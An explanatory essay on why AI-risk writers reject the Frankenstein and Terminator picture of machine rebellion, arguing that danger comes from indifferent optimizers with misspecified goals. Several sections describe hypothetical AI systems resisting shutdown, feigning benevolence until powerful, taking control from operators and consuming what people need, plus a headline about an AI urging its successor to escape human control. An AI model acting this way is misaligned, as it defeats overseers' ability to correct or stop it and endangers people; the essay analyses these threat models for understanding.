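# Why AI-risk writers reject the Frankenstein and Terminator picture of machine rebellion

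## The story of the creation that turns on its maker

In the rebellion trope, a made being turns on its makers out of resentment, hatred or a wish for freedom. Its most famous source is Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), and its most famous modern case is James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). People invoke both when they talk about artificial intelligence. Several of the best-known writers who warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, reject the comparison. They object mainly to the motive in these stories, because they think a machine could kill a great many people, possibly everyone, without resenting anybody. This matters in practice because a remedy for resentment may do nothing about a machine that has none.

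### What happens in *Frankenstein*

Victor Frankenstein, a student, builds a human-like being from dead matter and brings it to life. He finds the creature hideous and abandons him. The creature learns to speak and read by secretly watching a poor family, and he gathers firewood for them at night. When he finally shows himself, the son beats him and the family flees. Later he saves a girl from drowning, and her companion shoots him. The creature swears revenge on humankind, strangles Victor's little brother and frames an innocent servant, who is hanged. When he meets Victor again, he tells him all this and says, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." He promises that if Victor makes him a female companion, the two of them will leave for South America and trouble no one. Victor agrees but then tears the unfinished companion apart, partly because he fears the pair would have children.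 The creature kills Victor's closest friend and, on Victor's wedding night, his bride. Victor hunts him to the Arctic and dies aboard an explorer's ship. The creature mourns over the body and leaves, promising to burn himself to death.

The creature has already committed murder when he pleads his case on the glacier, and Victor later warns the ship's captain that the creature is eloquent and not to be trusted. Still, the events of the novel mostly support the creature's account. He does people several kindnesses before he seriously harms anyone, and each time they respond by beating him, shooting him or screaming. By his own account, he became hostile because he was abandoned and rejected, and Victor could have prevented this, or perhaps reversed it, by treating him decently.

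Some people who write about AI share that reading. In *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chicago newspaper *Windy City Times*, Patricca argues that Victor's great failure was walking away from the creature after making him. "We are Victor now," he adds. He draws a lesson about what makers owe to the things they make, rather than the usual warning that certain things should never exist.

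### How one novel became a pattern

Most people who invoke Frankenstein have a simpler story in mind, and they often use the name for the monster instead of the student who made it. James Whale's 1931 film did much to simplify the story. In the film, an assistant steals a criminal's brain for the experiment, so the monster's violence seems to come from the brain, and the monster cannot speak to explain it differently.

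Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", moved the story from one creature to a class of artificial workers. They rise against the humans they serve and kill all but one of them. Isaac Asimov, whose robot stories began to appear around 1940, called the fear that robots will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex". In *The Terminator*, a military computer network called Skynet, which according to one character saw all people as a threat, starts a nuclear war. It then sends a killer cyborg back in time to stop the leader of the human resistance from being born.

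Asimov was an early critic of the trope, but his objection differs from the one AI-risk writers make now. He had grown tired of plots in which robots destroy their creators, and he thought the fear behind them largely unreasonable because competent design could handle the danger. Engineers put guards on dangerous machines, so he gave his fictional robots built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell think the fear is reasonable and the design problem unsolved, but they dispute the stories' explanation of why the machine attacks.

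### The critics and their vocabulary

Yudkowsky is an American writer and self-taught AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He has argued since the early 2000s that a machine much smarter than people would by default destroy them. Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who spent many years at Oxford, brought the argument to a wide readership with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. The online weekly Air Mail describes him as one of the founding figures of modern AI and reports that he has called the technology both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s, to little effect until ChatGPT arrived. Its writer wonders whether Hollywood was partly to blame, because its films lulled people into thinking of runaway machines as science fiction.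 If so, the films have made the warning easy to ignore for anyone who associates it with killer robots.

These three usually describe the machine they fear as an *optimizer*, a system that selects whatever actions score highest on some *objective*. The objective is the goal in a form the system can use to rank outcomes. Neither word implies feelings or consciousness. A program that plans routes for delivery vans is a modest optimizer. Suppose its objective is to deliver each day's parcels in as few minutes as possible. If the fastest route at four in the morning runs past a row of bedrooms, the program will send the vans that way every night, because nobody included the residents' sleep in the score. The objective is then *misspecified*, meaning that it leaves out or distorts something its makers care about.

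A line of arithmetic shows what the critics mean by *indifference*. Write the program's score for a route as

score = −(delivery minutes) + *w* × (residents' welfare)

where *w* is the weight the program gives to the residents. A positive *w* would make it considerate, and it would accept some delay to let people sleep. A negative *w* would make it malicious, since it would accept some delay in order to wake them. With *w* at zero it is indifferent. The vans still wake people up, but only where the quick route happens to pass their windows. The machine of the rebellion trope has a negative *w*, often one that began positive and changed sign after mistreatment. The machine in the critics' argument has a *w* of zero, or close enough to zero that other terms in the score swamp it.

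*Misalignment* is the broader term for any mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Causes include a misspecified objective and training that instils a goal nobody wrote down. A machine that came to hate its makers would also be misaligned, so calling a machine misaligned leaves open what its motive is.

The delivery program follows a score that a person typed in. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are made differently, in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, developers have the model predict the next fragment of text across a huge amount of writing, and adjust its internal numbers after each attempt to make the right continuation more likely. In *post-training*, they train the model to behave in chosen ways, for instance by rewarding helpful answers, refusals of dangerous requests or completed tasks. Nobody writes out a full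 list of what the finished model should value. It also isn't obvious that the finished model is an optimizer at all. The training process optimizes something, but the resulting model might pursue a goal of its own, or several that conflict, or it might mostly imitate the people and characters in its training text. Unlike the creations Shelley and Čapek imagined, it has almost certainly been trained on *Frankenstein*, which has long been free to copy, and on many other stories about machines that revolt.

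### Three reasons a machine might harm people

Stories and arguments about dangerous machines tend to run together three different reasons for harm:

1. **Hatred.** The machine wants people to suffer or die, because of how they treated it or because of what it is.
2. **Threat.** The machine wants something else, and people might get in the way, for example by switching it off. It acts against them to protect its goal.
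3. **Side effect.** The machine wants something else, and pursuing it happens to destroy what people need to live. Their deaths play no part in the plan.

The critics deny that people should expect machines to hate them. They fear instead that a machine would harm people because they threaten its goal, or as a side effect of pursuing that goal. Bostrom (2014) gives an example of both in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview that Oxford's Martin School republished. He imagines a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It might respond to the threat of being switched off by eliminating humans, since it could make no paperclips while off. It might also use the atoms in human bodies to make more paperclips. This second harm is a slightly awkward fit for a side effect, because the machine would be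 using people and not merely disturbing them, but it belongs there since the machine would use a hillside with the right atoms in the same way.

Asked in the same interview whether such a machine would be evil, Bostrom said he hopes not, and added that most of the goals it might have are not "evil in themselves". He sees the danger in the sub-goals that an innocent-sounding goal produces once the system is powerful enough to achieve it fully. He is claiming that catastrophe does not require a hateful machine, which is weaker than claiming that such a machine is impossible. Somebody could presumably build one on purpose, and the arithmetic above allows a negative *w*.

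A machine that locks its operators out of the control room looks like a rebel whether it hates them or only treats them as a threat because they can reach the switch. The delivery program could come to treat residents as a threat with *w* still at zero. If residents start blocking the road with their cars, they affect delivery times, and a program capable enough to foresee this has a reason to act against them, even though it cares no more about them than it did before.

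The distinction matters because the two cases need different remedies. Shelley's creature asks for a companion, and Victor could have given him one. Kindness, company or freedom might settle a grievance, so a maker who fears hatred has good reason to offer them. None of these would change the paperclip machine's plans, because it has no grievance. Its makers must instead change its objective, or keep the machine too weak or too closely supervised to act on it. Someone who knows only the rebellion story may therefore prepare for the wrong problem, or assume the machine is safe because it shows no anger.

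Hatred explains some of these rebellions better than others. The creature in *Frankenstein* admits that he acts out of hatred. Čapek's robots roughly fit that description, though they also want to rule. Skynet, if one takes the character's brief explanation at face value, is better described as reacting to a perceived threat.

### The trope in late 2026

Writers regularly invoked both the novel and the film as this argument reached front pages in the autumn of 2026. In *AI's Frankenstein Moment* (2026), published in *TIME* on November 24, the literary scholar Joseph Luzzi argues that Shelley's book can help people understand and address AI. A month earlier, *What Is Special About Human Beings?* (2026), in the newsletter The Culturist, had pointed to "prophetic parallels" between the creature's artificial intelligence and modern AI.

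The most widely reported use came from the US vice president, J. D. Vance, in mid-September. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told the leading AI companies. He was talking about regulation, though out of context the line sounds like a warning about a creature that will rise against its makers. *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI carried in the Times of Oman, quotes him more fully. Vance asked why people at the frontier of the industry were announcing that they had built Frankenstein and then proposing a "one-world governance structure" as the answer. According to *Τζέι Ντι Βανς σε εταιρείες για ΑΙ* (2026), a report by the Greek broadcaster Skai.gr, he was criticizing Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had asked Washington to coordinate controls on AI, even in cooperation with China.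 Vance allowed that Amodei was sincere.

The monster in these remarks is also specifically a cybersecurity threat. Vance complained that Anthropic's newest models had produced a "cyber hacking tool" while companies desperate to defend themselves against it could not get the means to do so. When he told the developers to hand over tools to fight Frankenstein, he was talking about software that protects computer networks. The danger there is that human hackers will use a capable machine against other humans. This differs from the three reasons above because the machine needs no motive.

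Some coverage of JD Vance's "Frankenstein" remark still implied that the machine had a motive to rebel. The headline of CBN News's *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans, JD Vance Warns of 'Frankenstein'* (2026) paired the remark with an AI system urging its successor to escape human control. A reader who saw only that headline would reasonably conclude that the vice president feared a revolt.

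After a White House meeting with technology executives at the end of September, Vance said that many Americans who think of AI think of Skynet, picturing terminators that seize the nuclear weapons and robots that run around killing people. "That's just not gonna happen", he said, as IANS quoted him in *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He offered a more sober possibility, that people could build AI tools without taking care that they work and do not hurt anyone. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell would accept a good deal of this, because a misspecified objective is the kind of mistake a builder makes. They would add that if the product is capable enough, the mistake could be as deadly as anything in *The Terminator*.

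Some people who share these writers' alarm do not object to the comparison. In CBS News's *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), Coxon, who left Anthropic that September, said AI development "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*. Yet Times of Oman reports that he quit because he feared Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they could not control, and a system can escape control without any ill will toward its makers.

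## Why the critics expect indifference, not resentment

In the most famous sentence in this argument, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that people are made of atoms it can use for something else. The sentence comes from his chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where it is mostly about the AI's power, though on its own it sounds like a remark about temperament. It follows a scenario, which Yudkowsky admits he made up, in which an AI goes from predicting how proteins fold to building its own molecular machinery in about a week. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system and would not need robot armies. It would kill everyone unless it specifically took people into account when deciding what to build.

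The sentence about atoms depends on the scenario, because an indifferent machine that cannot get at anyone's atoms is much less alarming. A later paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), makes the argument with less exotic technology. It dismisses the idea that AIs would develop "primate-like resentment for their low tribal status". It points out that people need scarce resources to survive, and that an AI might use those resources, such as all the available solar and nuclear energy, for something else.

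Bostrom drew the same contrast in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He worries about a machine that pursues, "very competently", an objective other than the one people want, rather than one that would "hate or resent us for enslaving it". When Ford asked about the paperclip machine, Bostrom called it a cartoon example and described an AI that runs a paperclip factory. The AI is dumb at first, but it makes more paperclips as it gets smarter, and the pleased owner wants more progress. Eventually it is smart enough to realize that it could make far more by taking control away from humans and converting the whole planet. Its goal stays the same throughout. Bostrom said that almost any goal could replace paperclips, unless someone had specified it very carefully. According to Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014), Bostrom devised the example to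 expose flaws in how people picture superintelligence, which they tend to imagine as a particularly clever math nerd.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, compared the problem to King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and he starves because his food turns too, not because anyone is taking revenge on him. In technical terms, Russell wrote, a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, which is bad if people care about one of them. In another passage, which appears in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, he says the main concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness".

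Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* suggests why even a careful designer would struggle to list everything that matters. Someone who asks for help getting their mother out of a burning building does not think to add "without blowing the building up", because no human helper would consider it. The request therefore fails to rule out the plans that the person would rate worst.

### Resentment needs its own machinery

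In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asks what an AI would do if somebody punched it in the nose. A punched human gets a rush of adrenaline and makes a fist before thinking about it. Yudkowsky argues that this reflex evolved because hitting back made other people less likely to attack again. An AI without the reflex might note that a fist had bumped into its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. A more sophisticated AI could work out that retaliation deters attackers, but it would hit back only when doing so served its goals.

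Yudkowsky traces the urge to rebel to human evolution. Our ancestors lived in groups where politics helped decide who got food and mates, so they evolved to resent exploitation and low status and to overthrow the chief when they could. A mind with a different origin has no obvious reason to share these feelings. He adds that even an AI that tried to exterminate humanity would not make speeches about humans having had their time.

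In a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) offers a reason why people find it hard to believe that an AI would be indifferent rather than resentful. Suppose a complex trait needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently. Only one individual in 1,024 will have the whole trait. Natural selection therefore cannot build complex traits out of rare genes, so nearly all humans share the complex traits that humans have, including the basic emotions. Our ancestors never met an intelligent being without them.

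He also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told some subjects stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimeter of the earth. These subjects still tended to treat Uncomp as if it had human limits, though less than other subjects did with God in the same stories. The experiment supports the claim that people anthropomorphize without noticing, but it isn't direct evidence that they would also attribute grudges to a computer.

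The argument works best for an AI that engineers build from scratch, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2001. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of resentment, and a model might need some internal representation of anger to predict what an angry person will write next. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he allows that a fairly stupid AI might copy hitting back from human literature, or might burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. So even if intelligence doesn't require resentment, training on human writing might produce something like it. Only experiments on actual models can show how much this matters.

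### Why a machine without grudges might still be dangerous

A machine that resents nobody could be perfectly nice, so the critics need two more claims.

The *orthogonality thesis* holds that a highly intelligent system can have almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. An optimizer can be thought of as having one part that predicts the results of each action and another that scores those results. Better predictions help the system get high scores, but they don't change what scores highly. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the chess computer Deep Blue to show how little passion this requires. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without enjoying chess or wishing to prove itself. Reversing the sign of its scores would make the same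 search look just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

Some philosophers would object that moral knowledge is different from chess knowledge. On their view, anyone who really grasps that an act is wrong has at least some motive to avoid it, so a wise enough machine might conclude that making paperclips is wrong and stop. Yudkowsky rejects this view in a list of claims that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the other statements too "jargony" to judge. With that concession, he accepts most of what the critics need for their argument. The thesis is only that a capable machine could have goals that leave people out, and is not an estimate of how often developers will end up with one.

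*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that systems with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same means. A machine that proves theorems and a machine that makes paperclips can both benefit from more electricity, for example. Russell wrote that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

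Keeping one's goals is another such means. Ford asked Bostrom why a superintelligence wouldn't change its mind, as people do. Bostrom answered that it would judge the change by the goals it already has. A paperclip maximizer can foresee that if it comes to care about something else, the world will contain fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to keep its current goal. He made an exception for systems that are in a rush or only about as capable as a human, because they might corrupt their goals by accident.

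### An example with land

Suppose an AI system divides 100 units of land between factories, *m*, and farms, *f*. People need *f* = 30 to survive. The system's score is just *m*, so it picks *m* = 100 and *f* = 0, and everyone starves. The system replaces the farms because they occupy land that could hold factories, and nothing in its score rewards harming people.

Now give the system some concern for people, worth *w* for each unit of farmland up to the 30 they need:

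score = *m* + *w* × (farmland, up to 30 units)

Each unit of farmland now adds *w* to the score and takes the place of one unit of factory. With *w* = 0.5, keeping the farms would score 70 + 15 = 85, which is worse than 100, so the system still builds factories everywhere. With *w* = 2, keeping them scores 70 + 60 = 130, so the system keeps them and people eat. The two plans tie at *w* = 1, and below that the system keeps no farms. A system that cares about people slightly too little therefore behaves exactly like one that doesn't care about them. This result depends partly on the straight-line scoring. If the first few farms counted for much more than the last few, even a small *w* would save some of them, though perhaps not enough.

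*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of the first result. It assumes that everything people care about is subject to a shared limit, and that the system's score always rises when anything included in it increases. If the system settles on a final state, everything the score leaves out ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could reduce one of the omitted things, use what that frees to increase something in its score, and do better, so it would not have settled yet. In the paper's simulated recommendation system, people care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. When the score includes only the first two, total benefit to people rises for a while, then falls below where it started. People also end up worse off than at the start when the score includes any other two.

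The outcome changes if factories can use only 60 units of land. The indifferent system then builds on 60 and gains nothing from the other 40, so people can keep their 30 units of farmland. A hateful system, with *w* below zero, would still destroy the farms because each one lowers its score. Indifference is deadly only when the system has a use for what people need, so the critics' forecast depends on goals that are very hard to satisfy completely.

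An obvious remedy is to give machines modest goals. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this may not be enough. Its example is a machine that tries to produce exactly 15 widgets and loses points according to the square of any error. Its expected score is then

−(variance of output) − (average output − 15)²

A factory that makes 10 widgets half the time and 20 the other half averages 15, so the second term is zero, but the variance is 25 and the expected score is −25. The machine can raise its score by making production more predictable, which might mean taking over its suppliers or removing people who could interfere. In the land example, a system might take some of the spare 40 units to make sure it keeps its 60. The post shows that a modest goal can still reward control, but not that the reward is large, and a modest penalty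 for disturbing people might outweigh it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is the most general recent treatment. It compares a highly capable agent, whose fixed objective scores outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them, with three other agents. The first knows nothing about the world or what people want, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The second is extremely capable and maximizes a score unrelated to human wishes, so it remakes the world into something people would probably find worthless. The third, the closest in the paper to a hateful machine, maximizes the exact opposite of what people want and would typically do much worse still. The paper defines catastrophe without reference to this third agent, as any result below a safety threshold chosen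 between the harmless agent's result and the unrelated maximizer's.

Marklund and colleagues then prove a lower limit on how much information about human preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe. It is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the agent needs in case that outcome is unreachable. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest terabytes multiplied by millions or billions. However, the main proof assumes that knowing how people rate one outcome reveals nothing about how they would rate another, while modern training relies on generalizing between outcomes. A second proof lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the requirement would probably remain enormous. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization for later work. They also show that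 an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do some good even with a flawed objective.

### Why an indifferent machine might fight back

So far the system in the land example has harmed people only as a side effect. Suppose now that its operators have a 10% chance of stopping it before it builds anything. Its expected output falls to 0.9 × 100 = 90 units. If it can remove that chance by giving up 5 units, its expected output rises to 95, so it does. It would give up as many as 10 units to avoid being stopped, and this calculation doesn't include any fear of death.

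In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that without special precautions, an AI will resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines, even though nobody programmed it to. Loosemore (2014) quotes the prediction in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* in order to attack it. An AI that behaved as Omohundro predicted could look from outside as if it were revolting, or its behavior could go unnoticed. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, since its makers would otherwise destroy it. Shelley's creature, by contrast, tells Victor exactly what he resents.

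Two changes to the calculation might stop the system from resisting. If resisting lowered its score by 15 units instead of 5, it would do better to accept the risk that the operators stop it. If designers gave it the full 100 whether or not anyone stopped it, resisting would only lower its score by 5. Adjusting the score like this is easy in an example with two variables and much harder in a language model, where nobody has written the score down.

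### Misunderstanding orders or ignoring them

The critics agree that AI would not act out of resentment, but they disagree about what would go wrong. Russell compares the danger to the story of Midas, who asks for the wrong thing and gets it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this comparison can mislead people about the kind of machine to expect. They reject *anthropomorphism*, such as the idea that AIs will turn on humanity because we worked them hard without pay. They also reject what they call *mechanomorphism*, the habit of treating an AI as a "mere machine" that blunders on like a runaway lawn mower and never realizes that people wanted something else. They think an AI that is good at predicting the world will know what its operators meant. The fear in *If Anyone Builds It* is that the AI "won't care what we want, not that it won't know". They expect its goals to emerge from training in complicated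 ways, without anyone asking for them.

Russell's argument also applies to a machine that knows what people need. The system in the land example could know that people need 30 units of farmland and act no differently, because knowing this adds nothing to its score. Still, the difference in emphasis affects how people would address the problem. If the trouble is a badly stated objective, they can try to state it better, or revise it as they see the results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising it can work in their model. If training produces goals that nobody stated, the machine might understand even a perfect instruction and disregard it.

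Richard Loosemore thinks the whole family of scenarios is incoherent. In the one his title refers to, an AI meant to maximize human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He asks how a machine could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and yet believe that benevolence means forcing people into something they violently oppose. He argues that a superintelligence would know its own reasoning can go wrong, and that its programmers would tell it the drip plan was a clear case of this. Loosemore writes that the scenario makes sense only if the machine answers "I don't care." He expects a sensible machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself. He also thinks the scenarios assume a rigid, logic-based kind of AI that nobody has got to work, and he prefers designs closer to neural networks, in which many weak constraints jointly shape each decision.

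But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the machine to answer "I don't care." The machine learns something true about the programmers from their protest, but the protest is a reason to stop only if the machine already gives weight to what they meant. In an earlier exchange that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky similarly warned against imagining a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads its own code and kindly corrects the mistakes. He had also considered a separate piece of code that would check the machine's goals against the programmers' stated intentions. He liked the idea but worried that a machine told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine ordered to check first would rewire their brains before checking.

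This reply refutes the charge of incoherence, because a machine can understand a wish without sharing it, as people often do. A design closer to neural networks doesn't guarantee that the machine will share the wishes it understands. Loosemore's own examples of that design are the roughly seven billion humans alive when he wrote, some of whom are cruel.

But the reply doesn't show that training will produce a machine that knows what people want and ignores it. Developers train language models to work out what users mean and to act on it, often in the same exercises, so the two abilities might usually develop together. In that case Loosemore would be roughly right about the outcome, even if his argument from contradiction fails. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that being usually or roughly right isn't good enough with a system this powerful. In the land example, a machine with *w* = 0.9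 still builds factories on every farm, even though it cares about people quite a lot.

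## Whether films and novels are a fair starting point

Yudkowsky also thinks stories are a bad starting point for discussing AI, even if they get the machine's motive exactly right. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he reports that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response is a question about the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The people who ask don't believe the films are true, so he has to explain why using the films to start a conversation is harmful.

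### What a story leaves out

Unlike forecasters, storytellers need drama. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off robot warriors, but less fun to watch.

Yudkowsky thinks a viewer can't correct for this just by assuming, say, that real machines would win more often than film machines do. His reason is that a story has to commit to one version of events, while a forecaster can spread belief over several or say "I don't know". He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A novelist has to pick one weapon, and then a hundred other details. A short name like "*The Matrix*"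 then makes all those details feel like a single idea.

He puts a rough number on the problem. He calls the suggestion that AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a 100-bit proposition. One *bit* of evidence doubles the odds in favor of a claim, so a 100-bit proposition starts at odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, or one to a million trillion trillion. Evidence then moves the odds like this:

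- after 98 bits: 2⁹⁸ to 2¹⁰⁰, which is 1 to 4, or a 20% chance
- after 8 more bits: 256 to 4, which is 64 to 1, or a chance of more than 98%

Nearly all the evidence needed to show that an idea is likely goes into making it worth discussing in the first place, and only a little more is needed after that. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the evidence that would make that scenario worth discussing.

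The figure of 100 is only an illustration, and the argument weakens quickly as the claim gets vaguer. Suppose someone claims only that machines more powerful than people will do people great harm, and this claim starts at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰. Eight bits of evidence are then enough to raise the odds to 1 to 4. Yudkowsky's arithmetic therefore counts strongly against expecting the plot of a film, but much less against using the film as shorthand for its premise. It also counts strongly against detailed scenarios by AI-risk writers, including his own, in which an AI builds molecular machinery in a week.

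Films also affect which questions people ask. *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies and a long struggle, so they wonder who will win and who should. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI might have, or how much depends on what its builders do at the start. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as if those were the only options.

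The oddest mistake Yudkowsky describes is treating a film as a real past event. No nuclear war began on August 29, 1997, the date Skynet starts one in *Terminator 2*. Yet people object to building a very smart AI because it led to nuclear war in the film, as if that war had happened on another planet. Yudkowsky once caught himself doing something similar. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, before realizing that the character had never existed.

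His evidence for the psychological claim is weaker than his logic. Apart from anecdotes, he relies on experiments in which briefly seeing one word shifts people's estimates, and he suggests that a two-hour film must have a larger effect. Psychologists have since failed to replicate several well-known results of this kind.

### The Terminator on every article

Russell won't give an interview until the newspaper agrees not to illustrate it with a Terminator, according to Fortson, who interviewed him for *The Times* of London. The paper had already run a Terminator picture with a review of his book. Fortson finds the rule a little ironic, since in 2017 Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters and congressmen. The drones in the film are weapons and don't rebel against anyone. Russell worries that two people with a truck could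 launch a million of them. He apparently doesn't object to frightening fiction when it shows a danger he believes in.

Yudkowsky made his complaint on a podcast with the neuroscientist Sam Harris, who called spontaneous malice a "cartoon fear". In the transcript, MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Yudkowsky says that people on all sides are annoyed with journalists who illustrate every article with the Terminator, and that nobody sensible thinks computer chips will break the laws of physics and start wanting to do nasty things to people.

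Yudkowsky also thinks the paperclip example has come to resemble a film plot. As far as he knows, he was the first to mention paperclips. In his version, researchers fail to give an AI the goal they intended, and it ends up with a random one that happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes like paperclips. In Bostrom's cartoon version, an AI runs a paperclip factory. Yudkowsky objects that the people building advanced AI aren't dumb enough to tell it to make paperclips, and that scriptwriters need somebody to be stupid to create conflict.

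The journalist Kelsey Piper made a similar argument in 2021 on *The Weeds*, a policy podcast. She said that work on AI risk had suffered from "crazy sci-fi" in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and arrive with guns. She suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison. In response, the pseudonymous writer skluug, who says they have "zero relevant expertise", defended the film in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022).

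### What Skynet wants

Piper's complaint assumes that the machines in the film hate people, but skluug points out that Skynet only sees them as a threat. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet begins to learn very fast, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would put the mission at risk. HAL's reasoning resembles that of the land-dividing system that gave up some output to avoid being stopped.

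Fiction does have hateful machines, and skluug names two: the AI in *The Matrix* that gives a speech comparing humanity to a plague, and AM, from the story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*. But in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky remarked that the enemy AIs in the first two Terminator films don't have enough personality to be evil Hollywood AIs.

Yglesias (2022), the host who had asked Piper about the film, took skluug's side. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, he notes that the two films give slightly different accounts of why Skynet attacks. In the first, Skynet decides for itself that all humans are a threat. In the second, humans really are a threat because they are trying to kill it. Skynet has no quarrel with Russia, but it fires its missiles there because it knows the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

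Even so, the films don't match the critics' argument as closely as skluug suggests. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a machine will protect itself for the sake of some other goal, but the lines that skluug and Yglesias quote don't explain why Skynet wants to stay switched on. A viewer could just as easily conclude that it is afraid to die. In the second film, the trouble also begins when Skynet becomes self-aware, which sounds like the "spooky emergent consciousness" that Russell says is beside the point. But neither explanation involves resentment, so skluug is right about the motive and Piper is wrong.

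### Whether to admit the likeness

skluug rests the case for worrying about AI on two claims, that people may build something more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. These claims also make the films plausible as stories. If a writer denies any likeness to *The Terminator* and then describes a machine that exterminates humanity, the audience will wonder whether they have misunderstood or the writer is hiding something. skluug suspects that many people deny the likeness simply because they don't want to sound silly.

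Films have helped efforts to address a risk before. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that people had seen a comet hit Jupiter, and that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then drew wide attention just as efforts to track asteroids were winning political support. Ord isn't optimistic about repeating this success with other risks.

Yglesias adds that most people will never read *Superintelligence*, which he admits he "kinda skimmed". He also thinks the films handle politics well. Sarah Connor, the heroine, tries to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet, but in the third film it turns out that she only delayed it. Yglesias concludes that sabotage or a national ban won't work while rival militaries keep going, so somebody has to find out how to build a safe system. He would even welcome a hit film about Asimov's laws of robotics, because journalists could then explain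 why the laws fail. Yudkowsky gave Harris one explanation. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Since there is always a tiny chance that someone will come to harm, a robot that took the law literally would spend all its time preventing harm and never obey an order.

One of Yglesias's arguments is weak. He notices that AI researchers who don't worry about AI risk dislike the Terminator films, and takes this as good evidence that worried researchers should embrace them. But researchers would also dislike the films if they were misleading.

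skluug concedes several differences. Most of *The Terminator* is about a time-travelling cyborg, which nobody expects. Humans and machines fight on roughly equal terms, and the machines never do anything very clever, presumably because there would otherwise be no film. skluug's answer is that real AI risk would then be "worse than Terminator", which is hardly a reason to call it different.

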